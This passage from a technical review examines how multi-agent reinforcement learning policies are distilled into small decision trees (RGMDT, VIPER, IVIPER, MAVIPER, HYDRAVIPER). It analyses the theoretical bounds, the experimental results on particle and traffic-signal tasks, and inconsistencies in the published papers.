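where $Q_{\max}$ is the length of the longest list. Averaging over observations gives a bound proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,Q_{\max}$ for one agent. For a team of $n$, the proof replaces the agents with trees one at a time and adds up the losses, which gives a factor of $n$. The theorem as stated is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{T}^L) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\log_2(L+1) - 1}}\; n\, Q_{\max}\right)$$

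The $O$ means "up to some constant factor". The bound is looser for larger teams and larger returns, and tighter when each leaf groups similar observations. With $\epsilon$ held fixed, going from four leaves to 64 would roughly halve the bound. More leaves should also lower $\epsilon$, because the groups become smaller.

The theorem assumes finite numbers of observations and actions, and the logarithm in it comes from assuming that the trees are balanced. The expert used for comparison sees every agent's observation when choosing actions.

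### How the trees grow

Chen, Mei and colleagues sample observations and get the value list for each from the expert's critic. They then train a small network to assign each observation a group label. One term in the network's loss function pushes observations with similar lists towards the same label, and a second keeps the groups distinct and reasonably balanced in size.

A tree then learns to predict the labels. At each node, a support vector machine finds the straight boundary that separates the groups by the widest margin. Each boundary is defined by a weighted sum of features, so the tree is oblique.

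To coordinate the agents, the method grows their trees in turn, one level at a time. After adding a level to one agent's tree, it replaces the expert's actions for that agent with the tree's actions and recalculates the values before growing the next agent's tree. In the landmark example with single-feature tests, suppose agent 1's tree tests $x_1$ at 0.5. Agent 2's recalculated values would then favour whichever landmark agent 1's tree leaves free, even where the expert would have chosen the other. The best test for agent 2 is therefore also $x_1$ at 0.5, which gives the pair with 100% coverage.

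### Results by number of leaves

The multi-agent tests take place in a maze based on the predator-prey task. Two or three agents must reach a target in the corner at the same time, without hitting obstacles or each other. Their observations contain nothing about the target or their teammates. The comparison includes an ordinary tree fitted to recordings of the expert, several ensembles of trees, and MAVIPER.

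RGMDT was the only method to complete the task, both with two agents and two leaves per tree and with three agents and four leaves. Chen, Mei and colleagues report that with four or more leaves, its reward comes close to the expert's.

These trees are very small, but the task may be simple. A tree with two leaves can use at most two actions, and moving in two directions may be nearly enough to reach a fixed corner. The result shows that RGMDT finds good tiny trees where other methods don't. It is weaker evidence about tasks where the right action depends on a teammate's position, because these agents don't observe their teammates.

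The most useful result for separating the causes comes from removing parts of the method, in a multi-agent test where the full version had a mean reward of 41.95:

- Without growing the trees in turns, the reward fell to 16.29 and the team failed the task.
- Without the clustering step, it fell to 23.85 and the team also failed.
- With ordinary single-feature splits in place of the weighted sums, it fell to 26.16, and again the team failed.

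The largest drop came from removing the step that fits the trees to each other, which suggests that coordination accounted for more of the loss here than the type of test did. Two of the ensembles, which combine many trees, recovered most of the reward (36.79 and 37.76) when they replaced the weighted sums, but they are much harder to read. These results come from one task with a few training runs per method, so the order of the causes could easily be different elsewhere.

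Another test changed how the method measures similarity between value lists. The mean reward was 11.65 with cosine distance, 5.67 with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between entries, and 3.66 with straight-line distance. Grouping observations by which actions are good seems to work better than grouping them by the size of the expected return.

### The limits of the bound

The bound shows which quantities matter, but not how many points a team of trees could lose, because its constant factor is unspecified. Nobody could therefore use it to certify a particular set of traffic lights.

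The part about tree size is also poorly supported. Chen, Mei and colleagues state the bound inconsistently. In the theorem, the term for the number of leaves divides the bound. In the results section, a similar term multiplies it, which would make the bound grow as trees get larger. An appendix moves the term outside the square root. The proof supports the link between $\epsilon$ and return by deriving the dependence on $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for one round of growth, but it states the effect of further rounds without deriving it.

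The paper also calls cosine distance a proper metric, although its appendix says the triangle inequality may fail. It does fail for lists pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, where the two short distances are about 0.29 each and the long one is 1. This seems harmless because the proof uses only the distance from each list to its group's average.

A more serious problem is that, in the proof, the joint action chosen for a group can still depend on the other agents' observations. Suppose that agent 2 sees a coin, agent 1 sees nothing, and the team earns 1 if agent 1 names the side that is up. An expert that sees both observations always earns 1, but a tree that sees only agent 1's observation earns 0.5 on average. Agent 1 has only one possible observation, which matches its group's average exactly, and agent 2's tree can have a leaf for each side of the coin. So $\epsilon$ is 0 and the bound is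 also 0, although the team loses half its return. The bound makes sense if agents can use each other's group labels, but it does not cover trees that act on local observations alone, which are the ones most people want to deploy.

It also leaves out whether a few readable tests can reproduce the groups. In the landmark example, two groups separate the expert's actions perfectly, but no finite tree of single-feature tests can reproduce those groups. RGMDT avoids this problem by testing weighted sums of features, which are harder to read when there are many features.

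One also cannot compare $\epsilon$ between tasks, so one can infer little about the performance gap from a small $\epsilon$ alone. For the two observations that lost 0.5 by sharing a leaf, adding 10 to every value changes the lists to (11, 10) and (10, 11). The distance from each list to the average falls from 0.29 to about 0.001, but the loss is still 0.5. The bound stays about the same because $Q_{\max}$ rises from 1 to about 15.

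Lowering the upper bound on the loss doesn't guarantee a higher return. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, RGMDT's reward rose from 567 to 777 when the tree grew from 40 nodes to 64, with 80,000 training samples. With 800,000 samples, the reward fell from 467 to 459 for the same increase in nodes, and a random forest scored 490. The differences at 800,000 samples are well within the reported spread, but they provide no evidence that more nodes helped.

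Kinská and colleagues obtain a firmer guarantee by checking the finished tree. Their tool computes the tree's exact value with a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events and its probability. The tool accepts the tree only if the loss is within the user's limit. It requires a complete probabilistic model of the task and handles one controller, not a team of agents with separate views.

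## Copying a team of networks into trees

The simplest way to copy a network is to record what it does over many episodes and fit a tree to the recordings. A tree that matches the recordings closely may still play badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that once the student makes a mistake, it may encounter observations that never came up while the expert was acting, and its mistakes then compound.

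When the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a good expert keeps the pole almost upright, so the recordings contain hardly any states in which it leans. If the tree pushes the wrong way once, the pole may tip further than it ever did in the recordings, and the tree's next action is little better than a guess. Even a low error rate can cause this. A tree with a 2% chance of a mistake at each step makes at least one mistake in about 40% of 25-step episodes.

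That paper's remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm that runs the student and looks up what the expert would have done in each state the student reached. The training data then include the situations that the student's mistakes lead to and the actions that recover from them.

### VIPER step by step

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which adapts DAgger to decision trees. VIPER copies a single agent, using both the expert's policy and its Q-function.

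1. Play a batch of episodes with the current student. In the first round there is no student yet, so the expert plays.
2. Label every visited state with the action the expert would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the pooled data, picking each state with probability proportional to $V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$.
5. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time.
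6. Repeat with the new tree. After the last round, keep whichever tree did best in validation.

Pooling the data in step 3 matters because each new tree leads the agent to somewhat different states. A tree fitted only to the latest batch could repeat a mistake that an earlier round had corrected. Step 6 keeps the best tree because the last one may be worse. CART builds each tree from scratch, and a different test near the top can change the agent's behaviour in many states.

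The weighting in step 4 is VIPER's main addition to DAgger. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the expert's value functions, so the weight is the most reward that one wrong action could lose if the expert then took over. The weight is small when the pole is upright and barely moving, because the expert could correct almost any single push, and large when the pole is about to fall. A small tree has few tests, and the weights steer them towards states where a mistake loses a lot of reward.

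If an expert has no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action.

### Why the weights use lost return

Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with an exact formula for the student's loss. With $J$ for average return, $\hat\pi$ for the student and $T$ for the number of steps, it is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\hat\pi}}\big[V_t^*(s) - Q_t^*(s, \hat\pi(s))\big]$$

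Here $d_t^{\hat\pi}$ is the distribution of states that the student visits at step $t$. Each term measures how much return one action loses, even if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the expert would earn 10 from the start. The student's first action cuts that to 8, its second loses nothing, and its third cuts it to 5. If the student makes no more mistakes, it earns 5, and the losses of 2, 0 and 3 add up to the whole gap. This is another reason to collect data from the states the student visits, since those are the only states where its actions can lower the return.

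CART cannot directly use the value lost by picking a wrong action, because that loss depends on which wrong action the tree picks. VIPER instead counts every disagreement between the tree and the expert as the largest possible loss in that state. This makes no difference when there are only two actions. But if three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, VIPER penalizes the second as heavily as the third.

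Counting mistakes without weighting them can rank the worse of two students higher. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The expert walks left and, one cell before the end, turns into a side room worth $T$ points. A student that always goes left agrees with the expert in every cell but that one, and earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but earns less than one point below the expert's reward at the other end.

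On the Atari game Pong, with positions and velocities as inputs instead of the screen, VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 and 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21. DAgger, which doesn't use the weights, needed 3,459 and 7,967 nodes, respectively. A full tree of depth six has 127 nodes, so the last point took VIPER's tree well past the sizes that the multi-agent papers treat as readable. On cart-pole, by contrast, a tree with a single test kept the pole up for the full episode. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 96% of the network's reward.

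Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's loss, but only for a version of the method with a convex loss function. The loss is not convex for trees, so the bound does not cover VIPER itself.

VIPER's weights reduce the number of tests the tree uses for states where the choice of action hardly matters, but VIPER still copies the expert where a simpler policy would work, as in the comparison with OMDT in the previous section. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the expert poorly also performs poorly as a policy.

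### IVIPER: each tree among experts

Milani and colleagues extended VIPER to teams with two methods, IVIPER and MAVIPER. IVIPER runs VIPER separately for each agent. While it trains agent $i$'s tree, the other agents keep their expert networks, so they are effectively part of the environment.

The weights need one change. MADDPG's critic takes the actions of all the agents as input, so it cannot value agent $i$'s action without knowing what the others do. IVIPER therefore stores every agent's observation and expert action with each data point. Writing $x$ for all the observations together and $a_{-i}^*$ for the other agents' expert actions, the weight is

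$$w_i(x) = V_i^*(x) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^*(x, a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

Only the weights use this extra information.

Milani and colleagues recommend IVIPER when only one agent needs to be interpretable, or when the agents do not need to coordinate. In effect, it trains for the individual performance ratio, because it collects the data and picks the final tree with experts as teammates. Researchers can also train all the trees in parallel.

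The formula for the student's loss also applies to a team if $\hat\pi$ stands for the joint policy. The loss is then the total expected return lost through the team's joint actions, in the states that the team of trees visits. IVIPER instead collects its data in the states that one tree reaches with expert teammates. When every agent is a tree, the team therefore faces the same mismatch between training data and visited states that DAgger solved for a single agent. Several trees making mistakes together can reach situations that none of them saw in training.

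The weights can also miss states that matter to the team. Suppose two agents stand at a door, and the team earns 10 points if at least one of them holds it open. Both experts hold it. If agent 1 lets go while its teammate is an expert, the team loses nothing, so IVIPER gives the state a weight of 0 and leaves it out of agent 1's training set. It does the same for agent 2. Since neither tree is trained on this state, both may let go, and the team would then lose all 10 points.

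### MAVIPER: trees trained as a team

MAVIPER trains the trees together. In each round, the latest trees play as a full team, so the data come from the states they reach together. The experts' actions are still the labels. At the end, MAVIPER keeps the best set of trees from a single round instead of picking each agent's tree separately.

Its weights no longer assume that the teammates act as experts. They average over the actions the teammates could take:

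$$w_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[Q_i^*(x, a_i^*, a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^*(x, a_i, a_{-i})\Big]$$

At the door, agent 1's choice matters only if the teammate lets go. If the teammate's two actions count equally, the state's weight is 5, the average of 0 when the teammate holds on and 10 when it lets go. The state now enters the training set, and the tree learns to hold the door.

This formula is for fully cooperative tasks. For games with opponents, the published version averages over the opponents' actions and does not show the teammates' actions, so it is unclear how teammates affect the weights in physical deception and predator-prey, two of the three test tasks.

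MAVIPER also changes how the trees grow, adding one level to each agent's tree in turn and repeating until every tree reaches the depth limit. Before adding a level, it predicts for each data point whether each agent's finished tree will choose the expert's action. Because the trees are still incomplete, MAVIPER fits a temporary tree to the data at the relevant node and uses that tree's output.

It then removes the data points on which too few trees are likely to be right, because one agent's correct action may be of little use if its teammates get theirs wrong. The tree's tests can then be used to fit the remaining points. In the experiments, a point was kept only if at least $N-1$ of the $N$ agents' trees, including the one being grown, were likely to be right. For a team of three, that means at least two trees.

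With two agents, the rule is lenient because one correct prediction is enough to pass the filter. In the two-landmark example from the previous section, two trees that each test their own position are never wrong at the same time, so the filter would remove nothing, even though that team fails half the time.

The labels are another limitation, because each tree still learns what its expert would do among other experts, even where its teammates' trees will act differently. RGMDT, described in the previous section, goes further by recalculating the values after growing each teammate's tree.

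The predictions also take a lot of computation, because a direct implementation would fit a new tree for every data point. Milani and colleagues therefore store and reuse the temporary trees. Chen, Milani and colleagues later described earlier interpretable methods as giving up either performance or computational efficiency, and tried to keep both.

### The 2022 experiments

Milani and colleagues tested both methods on physical deception, cooperative navigation and predator-prey, using experts trained with MADDPG. They limited the trees to depths of two, four and six, ran each method ten times, and tested every policy in 100 episodes of 25 steps.

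Milani and colleagues compared IVIPER and MAVIPER with plain imitation, which fits a tree to recordings of the expert, and with fitted Q-iteration, in which a tree estimates the value of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. IVIPER and MAVIPER could use up to 300,000 data points, plain imitation 100,000 and fitted Q-iteration 30,000, but the researchers saw little improvement from giving the baselines more data in the ranges they tried. Fitted Q-iteration was also limited by having its inputs sorted into ten coarse bins, and they acknowledge that better bins might have helped it.

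#### One agent replaced

At depth six, MAVIPER's individual performance ratios were above 0.75 in all three tasks. IVIPER's were too, except for the adversary in physical deception. Milani and colleagues conclude that the trees lose "less than or around 20%" of the experts' performance. That is generous, since a ratio of 0.75 means a loss of 25%. They also don't say whether they inverted the ratio for cooperative navigation, where a lower score is better.

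The 20% figure also applies only when a single tree plays among experts.

In cooperative navigation, the methods did about equally well when a tree replaced one agent's network. In predator-prey with trees of depth two, only MAVIPER came close to the expert. Two versions of the paper differ on whether that result was for the predators or the prey.

#### The whole team replaced

The paper charts its main results for whole teams, but its detailed results give exact numbers for trees of depth four. The table shows teams of two defenders and two predators, each playing against opponents that kept their networks. The joint ratios are calculated from those scores.

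| Team's policies | Defenders cover both targets | Joint ratio | Predators' catches per episode | Joint ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 90% | 1 | 2.54 | 1 |
| MAVIPER | 76% | 0.84 | 1.37 | 0.54 |
| IVIPER | 32% | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Plain imitation | 26% | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 0% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

IVIPER's defenders fell 58 percentage points short of the networks, while MAVIPER's fell only 14 points short with trees of the same depth. Training therefore accounts for at least 44 points of IVIPER's shortfall. The remaining 14 could be due to training or the size limit.

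For the predators, MAVIPER's better training closed less of the gap between IVIPER and the networks, about 30%, and its predators still made only about half as many catches as the networks. Milani and colleagues suspect that the task is hard for small trees because each agent observes 22 or 24 features. But the result doesn't rule out better trees of this size.

The predator comparison also happens to favour MAVIPER. Depth four was the only depth at which its predators did significantly better than IVIPER's.

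Cooperative navigation is the clearest example of a problem that appears only when trees replace the whole team. The methods had looked similar when one tree played alongside experts, but when trees replaced all three agents, MAVIPER did significantly better than the others at every depth. IVIPER beat plain imitation at depth two and did about as well at depths four and six. Collecting data from the states each student visited, without considering the other students, therefore did little to help teams of larger trees in this task.

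#### Different opponents

Milani and colleagues also tested teams of depth-four trees against five kinds of opponent, four controlled by the different tree methods and one by networks. On average, MAVIPER's defenders covered both targets in 77% of episodes, compared with 33% for IVIPER, 24% for plain imitation, 0.4% for fitted Q-iteration and 89% for the networks. MAVIPER's predators made 2.51 catches per episode, compared with 1.98 for IVIPER's and 3.90 for the networks'.

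The summary table for these tests gives the wrong figure for prey trained by fitted Q-iteration. Milani and colleagues list 1.11 catches, which would make these prey the best of the tree-controlled prey, since fewer catches are better. In their detailed results, these prey average 2.40 catches, and 1.11 is the average for the network prey. MAVIPER's prey did best of the tree-controlled prey, at 1.76, as the paper's text also reports.

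The standard deviation in that table for MAVIPER's defenders is only 0.01, but it matches the spread between the five opponents, so it doesn't measure how much the defenders would vary from one training run to another.

Covering both targets is only part of defending them. The network adversary reached the true target in 71% of episodes against MAVIPER's defenders and 62% against the network defenders. It succeeded in 58% against the defenders trained with fitted Q-iteration, which almost never covered both targets. Those defenders may have given the adversary no useful clues about which target was true.

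A harder test is to hold the defenders fixed and train a new network adversary to beat them. Milani and colleagues found that the new adversary's gain over the original was smallest against MAVIPER's defenders at all three depths. Training may not have found the best adversary, so the defenders could be more vulnerable than they appeared in this test.

#### What the defenders' trees test

To find out why MAVIPER's defenders did better, Milani and colleagues examined which features mattered most in the depth-four trees from five of the ten runs. In MAVIPER's teams, one defender's tree most often relied on features of the first target, and the other's on features of the second. In IVIPER's teams, both trees relied mostly on the true target.

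This fits the difference in results, because the defenders succeed by splitting up. Splitting the targets in advance is also easy for small trees, because neither defender has to keep track of the other. However, feature importance does not prove that this division caused the higher success rate, and there were only five runs.

#### Removing parts of MAVIPER

Milani and colleagues then removed MAVIPER's changes one at a time, testing each variant on the physical deception task with trees of depth four. One variant grew the trees without predicting the teammates' actions, and another used IVIPER's weights. Each did worse than the full method, especially when both defenders used trees.

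Both variants still collected data with the whole team of trees and kept the best team from a single round. IVIPER does neither, so the experiment does not show how much of MAVIPER's advantage comes from those two differences. The test of the weights is also hard to interpret because physical deception is one of the tasks where the published formula averages over the opponent's actions. The door example shows why averaging over teammates' actions could help, but this experiment does not test that directly.

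## Weighting training by team value, and the traffic tasks where trees matched the network

MAVIPER coordinates the trees while growing them, which is slow because it has to keep predicting what the unfinished trees will do. HYDRAVIPER, which Chen and colleagues presented in October 2025, grows each tree separately and coordinates the team through the training data. All agents on a team learn from the same sample of situations, weighted towards those in which the team's joint action matters most.

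The rest of the method stays close to VIPER, except that the trees play together in each of the 100 rounds and HYDRAVIPER keeps the set that performs best as a team.

### One shared training set

Each expert has its own critic, so a team of $N$ agents has $N$ estimates of what a joint action is worth. HYDRAVIPER averages them:

$$\bar{Q}(o, a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Q_j^*(o, a)$$

Here $o$ is the combined observation of all the agents and $a$ is the team's joint action. The weight of a data point is the difference between the experts' joint action $a^*$ and the worst joint action the team could take:

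$$w(o) = \bar{Q}(o, a^*) - \min_{a} \bar{Q}(o, a)$$

Any opponents in the task take their experts' actions in both terms. The probability of drawing a data point for the training set is proportional to its weight.

The table shows the team's reward in the door example from the previous section, where both experts hold on.

| | Agent 2 holds on | Agent 2 lets go |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 holds on** | 10 | 10 |
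| **Agent 1 lets go** | 10 | 0 |

The experts' joint action is worth 10 and the worst joint action is worth 0, so HYDRAVIPER's weight is 10. IVIPER gives this state a weight of 0 because it changes only one agent's action at a time. MAVIPER gives it a weight of 5. If the two critics estimated the bottom-right cell at 0 and 4, their mean would be 2 and HYDRAVIPER's weight would be 8.

A shared weight can also be too high for some agents. Suppose the team earns 10 points if agent 1 brakes, whatever agent 2 does. HYDRAVIPER gives the state a weight of 10 for both agents, whereas IVIPER and MAVIPER would give agent 2 a weight of 0. Agent 2's tree may then use one of its few tests to copy an action that makes no difference. In a large team, the worst joint action may also be one that no reasonable set of trees would choose.

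The weights also don't help when two tests look equally good for each agent but only some combinations work for the team. In the two-landmark example, the team earns 1 if the agents split up and 0 if they don't, wherever they start, so every state has the same weight. But if CART breaks the ties at random, about half of the 100 rounds will produce a pair of trees that always covers both landmarks. Evaluating each round's trees as a team would find such a pair. This may partly explain how HYDRAVIPER can grow trees separately and still coordinate them.

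### Saving episodes for later rounds

Early trees play badly and reach many states that the final trees never will. IVIPER and MAVIPER collect the same number of episodes in every round, but HYDRAVIPER collects fewer at the start to leave more of its budget for later rounds, when the trees are better.

The weights come only from the experts' critics, which don't change during training, so a data point with a weight of 0 keeps that weight in every later round and never enters a training set. After each round, HYDRAVIPER therefore counts the data points with a negligible weight and collects just enough new episodes to replace them.

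In cooperative navigation, the experts play 50 episodes of 25 steps in the first round, which gives 1,250 data points. If 300 of these have negligible weights, the trees play 12 episodes (300 steps) in the next round. Each round counts the negligible weights in the data from all earlier rounds, so the batches tend to grow, up to a limit of 50 episodes. Once the training budget runs out, the remaining rounds fit new trees to fresh samples of the existing data.

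### Picking a team of trees

After 100 rounds there are 100 sets of trees to choose from, and testing them all equally would waste episodes on the bad ones. Chen and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of coins looks for the slot machine that pays best. Their rule is a version of UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives the next validation episode to the set of trees with the highest value of

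$$\hat\mu_m + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln B}{n_m}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_m$ is the average return per step of set $m$ so far, $n_m$ is the number of episodes it has played, $B$ is the total number of validation episodes, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for sets that have been tested little. With $B = 5{,}000$ and $c = 4$, it is 1.38 after 18 episodes and 0.58 after 100. A set that has played 18 episodes would therefore play next, ahead of a leader that has played 100, even with an average return per step 0.7 lower.

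The theoretical guarantee for this rule requires $c$ to be about 220 in cooperative navigation, but in practice 4 worked best and 8 was already too cautious.

Before applying its bandit rule, HYDRAVIPER plays every set $2 \ln B$ times, rounded up, for a budget of $B$ episodes. With 5,000 episodes, that is 18 plays per set, or 1,800 episodes in total. With 1,500 episodes, it is 15 plays per set, which uses the whole budget and leaves no episodes for the rule to allocate. The largest budget in the traffic tasks was 1,000 episodes, but this step alone would take 1,400, so Chen and colleagues can't have applied the rule there exactly as published.

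### Splitting a large team

To find the worst joint action, HYDRAVIPER has to check every combination of the team's actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with team size. The seven intersections in Ingolstadt have 1,944 combinations. Splitting the intersections into two groups leaves 72 combinations in the larger group and 27 in the other.

Chen and colleagues tried grouping intersections by how close they are on the road network and by how much their actions affect each other's Q-values. At the full budget, splitting the team cut the runtime by up to 47% and left queue lengths about the same. Assigning intersections to groups at random gave much less consistent results. The best grouping used the Q-values and put together some intersections that aren't neighbours.

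When HYDRAVIPER splits a team into groups, it validates each group's trees alongside the experts of the other groups, so it could miss clashes between trees in different groups, much as IVIPER misses clashes between individual trees. The Ingolstadt results show no sign of this, but seven intersections along one road are an easy test.

### Four tasks, ten runs

Chen and colleagues tested HYDRAVIPER on cooperative navigation, physical deception and the two traffic corridors. They trained the experts for the first two tasks with MADDPG for 60,000 episodes. They trained the traffic experts with MPLight, a form of deep Q-learning in which all the intersections share one network, for 500 episodes of about 42 simulated minutes each.

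All trees had a maximum depth of four. The full budget was 5,000 training and 5,000 validation episodes in the particle tasks, and 1,000 of each in the traffic tasks. The low budget was 500 training and 1,500 validation episodes in the particle tasks, and 100 of each in the traffic tasks. Scores are means over ten runs with different random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher scores are better only in physical deception.

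| Policies | Cooperative navigation, penalty | Physical deception, reward | Cologne, queue length | Ingolstadt, queue length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 122.67 ± 1.67 | 8.19 ± 0.50 | 18.94 ± 2.49 | 23.01 ± 1.10 |
| IVIPER | 160.87 ± 4.31 | 6.94 ± 0.52 | 22.06 ± 2.91 | 21.51 ± 2.13 |
| MAVIPER | 144.35 ± 2.12 | 7.74 ± 0.82 | 25.85 ± 5.22 | 24.26 ± 2.54 |
| HYDRAVIPER | 144.48 ± 2.67 | 7.72 ± 0.53 | 16.72 ± 1.51 | 19.77 ± 1.51 |
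| HYDRAVIPER, low budget | 144.84 ± 2.12 | 7.12 ± 0.84 | 18.77 ± 3.69 | 21.87 ± 1.59 |

HYDRAVIPER was also much faster. These are the times needed to extract the trees, in seconds:

| Method | Cooperative navigation | Physical deception | Cologne | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVIPER | 2,445 | 2,017 | 33,841 | 75,928 |
| MAVIPER | 21,189 | 11,782 | 37,504 | 58,676 |
| HYDRAVIPER | 206 | 1,174 | 13,652 | 11,264 |
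| HYDRAVIPER, low budget | 181 | 388 | 1,865 | 6,462 |

In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER took almost six hours to produce trees that HYDRAVIPER matched in three and a half minutes. Faster training makes it practical to retrain the trees after someone finds a fault, though it doesn't narrow the performance gap by itself.

### The last 18% in cooperative navigation

Trees fitted only to recordings of the experts had a penalty of 221.19 ± 8.58, about 98 points (80%) more than the networks. IVIPER reduced the excess to about 38 points (31%), and MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER reduced it to about 22 points (18%).

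Further training data did not remove the rest. The table shows how much higher the penalty was than the networks' at each budget.

| Training episodes | Validation episodes | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 31% | 18% | 18% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 32% | 19% | 17% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 35% | 20% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 32% | 18% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 33% | 18% | 17% |
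| 500 | 1,500 | 37% | 25% | 18% |

HYDRAVIPER stays between 17% and 21% throughout. MAVIPER reaches nearly the same level using a very different method, unless both of its budgets are small. The remaining loss therefore probably comes from something the two methods share. Both limit trees to depth four, test one feature at a time, and use the experts' actions as labels.

If the depth limit were the cause, deeper trees should do better. In cooperative navigation, Chen and colleagues found that trees of depth four beat those of depth two and three. They explain that an agent's best action depends on the positions of the other agents and the landmarks, which the shallower trees can't adequately represent. But trees of depth five did slightly worse than trees of depth four, both in this task and in the other three.

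Chen and colleagues ran this test only at the low budget, so they suspect there was too little data to coordinate the deeper trees. But 500 episodes provide 12,500 data points, or about 390 for each of the 32 leaves in a full tree of depth five. That seems plenty for choosing an action in most states, though few of those points may come from situations where the trees' mistakes interact.

More data didn't help at depth four, and more depth didn't help with little data, but nobody tested a tree of depth five or six at the full budget. Until someone does, the 22-point gap could come from the size limit, the features the tests use, or labels that assume expert teammates.

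#### What the team weights contributed

Chen and colleagues also replaced HYDRAVIPER's training weights with IVIPER's, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Performance fell at both budgets in cooperative navigation and in Cologne. The drop was smaller in Cologne, where scores vary more from run to run. This test is better evidence for team weights than the comparison with IVIPER itself, because IVIPER also differs from HYDRAVIPER in using experts as teammates when it collects data and picks trees.

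Chen and colleagues then removed the adaptive collection of episodes and the bandit rule. Either one alone usually improved the score, but in cooperative navigation at the low budget, using only one made HYDRAVIPER worse. They conclude that these two parts mainly make training more stable. The improvement from the bandit rule at the low budget is hard to explain, because under the published formula the initial tests would use up all 1,500 validation episodes.

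### Near-equal reward in physical deception

HYDRAVIPER's defenders earned 7.72, compared with 8.19 for the networks, and the confidence intervals overlap. The match looks less certain given the scores at other budgets. With 5,000 training episodes and only 1,500 for validation, the trees earned 6.85 ± 0.70, clearly below the networks.

Reward may also understate the gap. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the defenders covered both targets, and in the 2022 experiments MAVIPER's defenders did this less often than the networks. HYDRAVIPER earns almost the same reward as MAVIPER, so its trees could well have a similar shortfall in coverage.

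### Shorter queues in the traffic tasks

In both traffic tasks, the trees from HYDRAVIPER produced shorter average queues than the network they copied. The evidence is much stronger for Ingolstadt than for Cologne.

In Cologne, the average queue was 16.72 with the trees and 18.94 with the network, but the intervals overlap. Across the six budgets, the trees' average queue ranged from 16.72 to 20.06, with no clear trend as the budget shrank. That range is wider than the difference between the trees and the network, and the trees did slightly worse than the network at two budgets. These results suggest that the trees matched the network.

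In Ingolstadt, the queues were 19.77 and 23.01, a reduction of 14%, and the intervals do not overlap. HYDRAVIPER's trees also had shorter queues than the network at all six budgets, with an average of about 20.1. Chen and colleagues write that the trees substantially outperform the expert at every budget, but this is slightly overstated because the intervals overlap at both training budgets when 100 validation episodes are used.

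Team coordination seems to have mattered less here than in cooperative navigation. Plain imitation produced queues of 137.67 in Cologne and 169.43 in Ingolstadt, about seven times as long as the network's. IVIPER, which trains each tree while experts control the other agents, cut them to 22.06 and 21.51. Almost all of the gap therefore disappeared once the training data included states the trees reached. A wrong choice of green light lengthens a queue, and recordings of a competent expert contain few long queues, so a tree trained only on those recordings sees few examples of how to recover.

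MAVIPER did worst of the three methods in both corridors, possibly because of its filter. Under the rule from the 2022 experiments, the filter would keep a data point in Ingolstadt only if at least six of the seven trees were likely to be right. If each tree were right 75% of the time, independently of the others, the filter would discard more than half the data. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

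#### A tree for one intersection

Chen and colleagues print one of the Ingolstadt trees, trained at the low budget. It has 10 tests and 11 leaves, and chooses among three light settings. Each test checks the number of vehicles waiting to make a particular movement against a threshold. The top test is whether fewer than two vehicles are waiting to turn left from the westbound side street. If so, the tree mostly serves north-south traffic on the main road; otherwise, it gives more time to traffic turning out of the side street.

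Four of the ten tests concern the same left-turn queue, so a traffic engineer could quickly see which queue most influences this policy. Unlike some of the trees in earlier sections, this one has named features and is small enough to read in full. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that only a user study could show how useful the trees are in practice.

### How a tree can beat the network it copied

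The Ingolstadt trees must have acted differently from their expert in ways that helped. A weak expert, the choice among 100 sets of trees, and the trees' simplicity could each have contributed.

#### A weak expert

Training for 500 episodes is not obviously too short. The 60,000-episode figure is for a different task and algorithm, and in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, MPLight converged in about 100 episodes on an artificial grid of 16 intersections.

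MPLight itself may be the problem. The same benchmark also includes IDQN, which trains a separate network for each intersection. On the Ingolstadt corridor, the average queue was 1.34 with MPLight and 0.67 with IDQN. In Cologne, it was 5.4 with MPLight and 0.87 with IDQN. The explanation given with the benchmark is that one shared network may not suit intersections with such different layouts.

These queue lengths are on a different scale from those of Chen and colleagues, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. But if the ratio in Ingolstadt carried over, a 14% improvement on MPLight would still leave the trees far behind IDQN. Beating MPLight is therefore weak evidence that trees can match the best networks on these roads.

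The expert's weakness explains why the trees had room to improve on it, but not how they did so when they were trained to copy its actions. It also doesn't explain why their clear advantage was in Ingolstadt, since MPLight was furthest behind in Cologne in the benchmark.

#### Choosing among 100 sets of trees

Picking the best of many students favours the trees, and this advantage could be large with MPLight as the expert, because MPLight's training can diverge. On a larger Ingolstadt road network in the benchmark, its lowest average delay was 78 seconds, in episode 64, but training then diverged and the delay ended above 200 seconds. An earlier version of the expert might have done better than the one the trees copied.

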